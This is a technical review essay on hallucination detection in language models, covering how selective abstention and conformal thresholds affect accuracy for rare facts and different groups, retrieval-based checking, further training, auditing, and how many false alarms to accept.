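Selective classification lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is low. This usually raises average accuracy, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can help most in groups where accuracy is already high. They used five image and text datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies a particular label. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, a common treatment. A classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who may be undiagnosed and untreated.

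The MultiNLI dataset tests whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers raised the confidence threshold until the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. In a dataset of celebrity photographs sorted by hair color, accuracy in the worst group fell. For the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

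Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centered on 1 and the other on −0.5. Without a threshold, the model is right in 84% of cases in the first group and 31% in the second. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 1, it is right in 96% and 18% of the cases it still answers.

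Models are often wrong more than half the time on rare facts, but accuracy doesn't have to fall in this way. In Jiang and colleagues' test on ultra-rare diseases, one model was usually wrong but clearly less confident when it was wrong. In the worst groups in Jones and colleagues' study, a misleading cue produces confident errors, which are closer to associated hallucinations than to guesses about obscure subjects.

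Later papers raise similar concerns. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention lowered the overall error rate without making outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferring uncertain cases to people isn't neutral, because uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups.

The gaps depend on how cases are grouped. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that track what students know declined about 20% of cases overall, and 19% to 22% in each gender category. But they declined 15% to 18% of cases for younger students and 22% to 29% for older ones. Declining seems to affect groups unequally when the grouping is related to how difficult the cases are for the model, as is likely with rarity.

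*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that confidence-based abstention falls disproportionately on small subgroups, and proposes using evidence from the broader groups that contain them. Isolated facts, however, have no broader group that could supply the answer. Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention, and declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy in all groups. Their method required group labels during training. Their result suggests that improving a model's knowledge of rare facts could do more than adjusting the abstention threshold afterwards.

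### Thresholds with guarantees

Conformal calibration can put a ceiling on the false alarm rate. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, compare the suspicion score for each new question with the scores for a set of questions that the model answers correctly:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration questions with at least as high a score}}{1 + \text{number of calibration questions}}$$

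If 19 of 1,000 calibration questions look at least as suspicious as the new one, $p$ is about 2%. Flagging only when $p$ is 5% or less keeps the average false alarm rate at about 5%, if new questions resemble the calibration set. Li and colleagues calculate $p$ for several detectors and flag a question if any $p$ is low enough, using stricter cut-offs to allow for the number of detectors. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the combination caught 72% to 77% of hallucinations on two collections of questions and 86% to 90% on TriviaQA.

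The guarantee covers only the average, so a detector that flagged 1% of common truths and 41% of rare ones could satisfy it. It also leaves out facts that the model gets right only some of the time. Li and colleagues usually required at least 18 of 20 sampled answers to be right before they counted a question as one the model could answer. If a model answered a question about a rare fact correctly in 12 of 20 samples, flagging that question would count as catching a hallucination.

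Calibrating separately on rare facts would address the first problem, but it takes many examples. With $n$ calibration questions, $p$ can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% ceiling requires at least 19 correct answers about rare facts. If 5% of the answers are correct, experts would have to check about 380 to find those 19. Even then, the threshold would be the highest of 19 scores, so it would be very imprecise.

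*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) calibrates on about 600 hallucinated examples per dataset. This guarantees the detector will catch a chosen share of similar hallucinations, but does not limit false alarms.

Another approach is to guarantee the accuracy of the claims that remain after filtering. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They then removed doubtful claims, aiming for a fixed chance that at most three false ones remained in each biography. With one threshold for everyone, the chance of meeting that standard varied with the popularity of the person's page. Letting the threshold depend on page views made the chance nearly equal across people, but the method then kept fewer claims about people with rarely viewed pages and more about popular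 ones. Only 1.5% of the biographies covered people whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a month, so the method had few examples of the most obscure people.

In tests on medical questions, Cherian and colleagues also let the level of the guarantee vary. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee that no false claims remained required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee allowed almost the whole answer to stay. A user who can check the answer may prefer the longer version with an accurate probability. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo also checked its own claims against reference answers, so a true claim missing from the reference could count as unsupported.

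*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also found that a threshold based on features of the input made results more reliable for subgroups. But adjusting thresholds to the input can greatly reduce the share of questions a model answers, as Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They tested three small models on school science questions and aimed to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. In the main test, where the mix did not change, the error rate with separate thresholds by difficulty never exceeded 10% in 500 trials for two of the models. But the share of questions answered fell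 from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Salem and colleagues defined difficulty mainly by the model's uncertainty, not by rarity. They also excluded groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples. Under their formula, certifying a 10% error limit for a group with 95% confidence requires at least 29 answered examples with no errors. Spreading the 5% risk over five groups raises the minimum to 44 in each group. A model that is usually wrong about a group of rare diseases could meet the limit only by declining nearly every question about them.

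Guaranteeing equal accuracy among the answers that pass usually requires a stricter threshold for rare facts, while guaranteeing equal false alarm rates requires a looser one. Neither threshold gives the detector new information, and Guo and Li point out that adjusting a threshold only trades missed falsehoods against rejected facts.

### Checking against documents

Retrieval adds information by searching for documents on the subject and either giving them to the model or comparing them with its answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested such a comparison with Llama 3.1 8B on Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of similar scientists. Semantic entropy was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.528. A checker that had both scientists' full profiles and compared the evidence for each reached 0.987. Checking only the chosen answer against the profiles gave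 0.809, so considering the alternative helped.

Hu and colleagues report the same comparison and caution that the methods had access to different information. The profiles were also complete and correct, which search results for an obscure subject may not be. The same checker scored close to chance on school mathematics problems (0.506) and on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage (0.526).

A failed search is weak evidence that a fact is false. Liu and colleagues' citation checkers, for example, often flagged genuine cases that were missing from a database. A system should therefore distinguish between finding a source that contradicts a claim and finding no source at all. A contradiction could justify blocking an answer, but a missing source is a reason to refer the answer or attach a warning.

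Tracing an answer to the documents the model learned it from could be particularly useful for rare facts. Memorization-based detectors flag answers that depend on a single page, but an expert would have only that page to read and could judge whether it is an official record or an anonymous comment. Finding the page is hard, because measuring a document's influence directly requires training models with and without it, and searching the training data requires access that most companies don't give. A search may also find a page that contains the fact but had little influence on the answer. If the page that did influence the answer is wrong, tracing leads the expert to the source of the error, but they need an independent source to recognize it.

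### Training on the field's facts

Further training could reduce false alarms by exposing the model to rare facts more often. Guo and Li argue that such training tends to increase the share of a model's memory used for these facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store facts much better after hundreds of exposures in varied wording. If recall also becomes more reliable, a stability-based detector will flag fewer of the model's true answers.

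Someone has to choose and check the facts before a model is trained on them, and new rulings or treatments will still be missing. Errors in the training material can become confident falsehoods, as Slocum and colleagues showed by implanting false claims. Two of the three specialized models that Jung and Gonen tested were also more likely than their general counterparts to describe invented terms as real.

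Repeating some facts more than others in training can also bias a model. Tong and colleagues trained three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. When the researchers repeated a shared fact more often for one person, the models favored that person more in questions that mentioned the fact. The effect grew with repetition in all three models, though it was much larger in Ministral-3 than in Llama-3.2. A medical model trained repeatedly on one disease's symptoms might therefore diagnose that disease too often in patients who have a similar one. Developers would also need to recalibrate the detector after any such training.

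### Combining familiarity with other signals

A system can use familiarity and consistency together to decide how to handle an answer. When the subject is unfamiliar and the answers vary, the model is probably guessing. If the answer never changes, the model may have stored a rare truth or may be following a pattern, so it makes more sense to check the answer than to block it. Consistent answers about familiar subjects are usually right, but they also include associated hallucinations.

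*Popular but Wrong* tested a related combination by training a small network to predict whether an answer was right from the probability the model gave it and measures of popularity. The most useful popularity measure was how many Wikipedia articles mention both the subject and the answer. Across six models, the share of correct predictions rose from 77.1% with probability alone to 83.7% with the popularity measures added. For film directors it rose from 81.9% to 91.4%, but for basketball players' birthplaces only from 68.7% to 71.8%. Few articles mention both a player and the player's birthplace, so the popularity measures helped least where facts were sparse. A detector that gives lower scores to answers with few joint mentions could also wrongly flag more true answers about rare facts, but the study didn't measure false alarms by rarity.

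Combining confidence scores better can preserve more claims without weakening the guarantee. In Cherian and colleagues' medical tests, a learned mixture of four scores kept 39% of claims at the same 90% guarantee, compared with 24% for a single score.

Uncertainty measures mostly flag answers the model is unsure of, so detecting confident falsehoods requires a different kind of signal. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found that detectors based on these measures rate answers that express uncertainty as more suspect than confident errors. For the same reason, *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) recommends adding retrieval and editing the model's stored knowledge.

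Tong and colleagues' detector looks for the phrase that misled the model. In one example, the model had to identify a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. It chose Eric Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, over Rod Stewart. The detector removes the most influential phrase and checks how the model's preference changes. If a misleading association caused the error, the preference tends to shift to the right answer. If the original answer was right, the model more often ends up with no clear preference.

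On the questions about scientists, this method had an AUROC of 0.910 when the model had shown knowledge of the relevant facts, but 0.794 on the full set. It is therefore more useful for detecting false associations than missing knowledge. It also needs a second candidate answer and many extra runs of the model.

### Auditing the answers that pass

None of these methods measures how many falsehoods it misses in everyday use. To find out, experts have to check a sample of unflagged answers as well as the flagged ones. In the 1,000-answer example with the higher false alarm rate, 60 of the 532 unflagged answers are false. An audit of 100 unflagged answers would find about 11 false ones and put the error rate between roughly 5% and 18%. If errors are rarer, the sample has to be larger. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, experts would have to check about 300 answers and find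 no errors.

A random audit would include few rare facts. In the first example, they make up only about 6% of the true answers that pass, so an auditor should deliberately sample more of them. Even an expert may not know an obscure fact, and will then need time to find a source. The results can help developers adjust thresholds or decide which facts to add in further training, but the audit doesn't protect users who have already relied on a false answer.

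### How many false alarms to accept

Accepting many false alarms is easiest to justify when a missed error is grave and a second check is available. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of cancer screening, where a missed cancer can delay treatment but a false alarm may lead only to more checks. In the 1,000-answer example, even the detector with the 41% rate blocks 140 falsehoods, though it also blocks 328 truths. Blocking the flagged answers is better than passing everything if a false answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as the loss of a true one. For drug doses, the ratio of harms could be far higher.

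A more cautious model doesn't always give fewer correct answers. In *KGHaluBench*'s test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the subject correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama declined to answer far more often, and its hallucination rate was 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

But accepting more false alarms may do little to prevent the most serious errors. Suppose the 60 falsehoods that pass are confident and have the same range of scores as the 472 truths that pass. Lowering the threshold to catch 30 of those falsehoods would block about 236 more truths, or nearly eight for each falsehood caught. A wrong dose for a common drug may well be among the falsehoods that still pass. Checking every dose against a reference would catch it without blocking any correct answers about rare diseases.

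Blocking a true answer can also do serious harm. A doctor may consult the system because nobody in the hospital recognizes a patient's illness. If the model produces the right diagnosis and the detector blocks it, the patient may go without treatment, just as after a missed cancer. The system could instead show the diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility and suggest a test that could rule it out.
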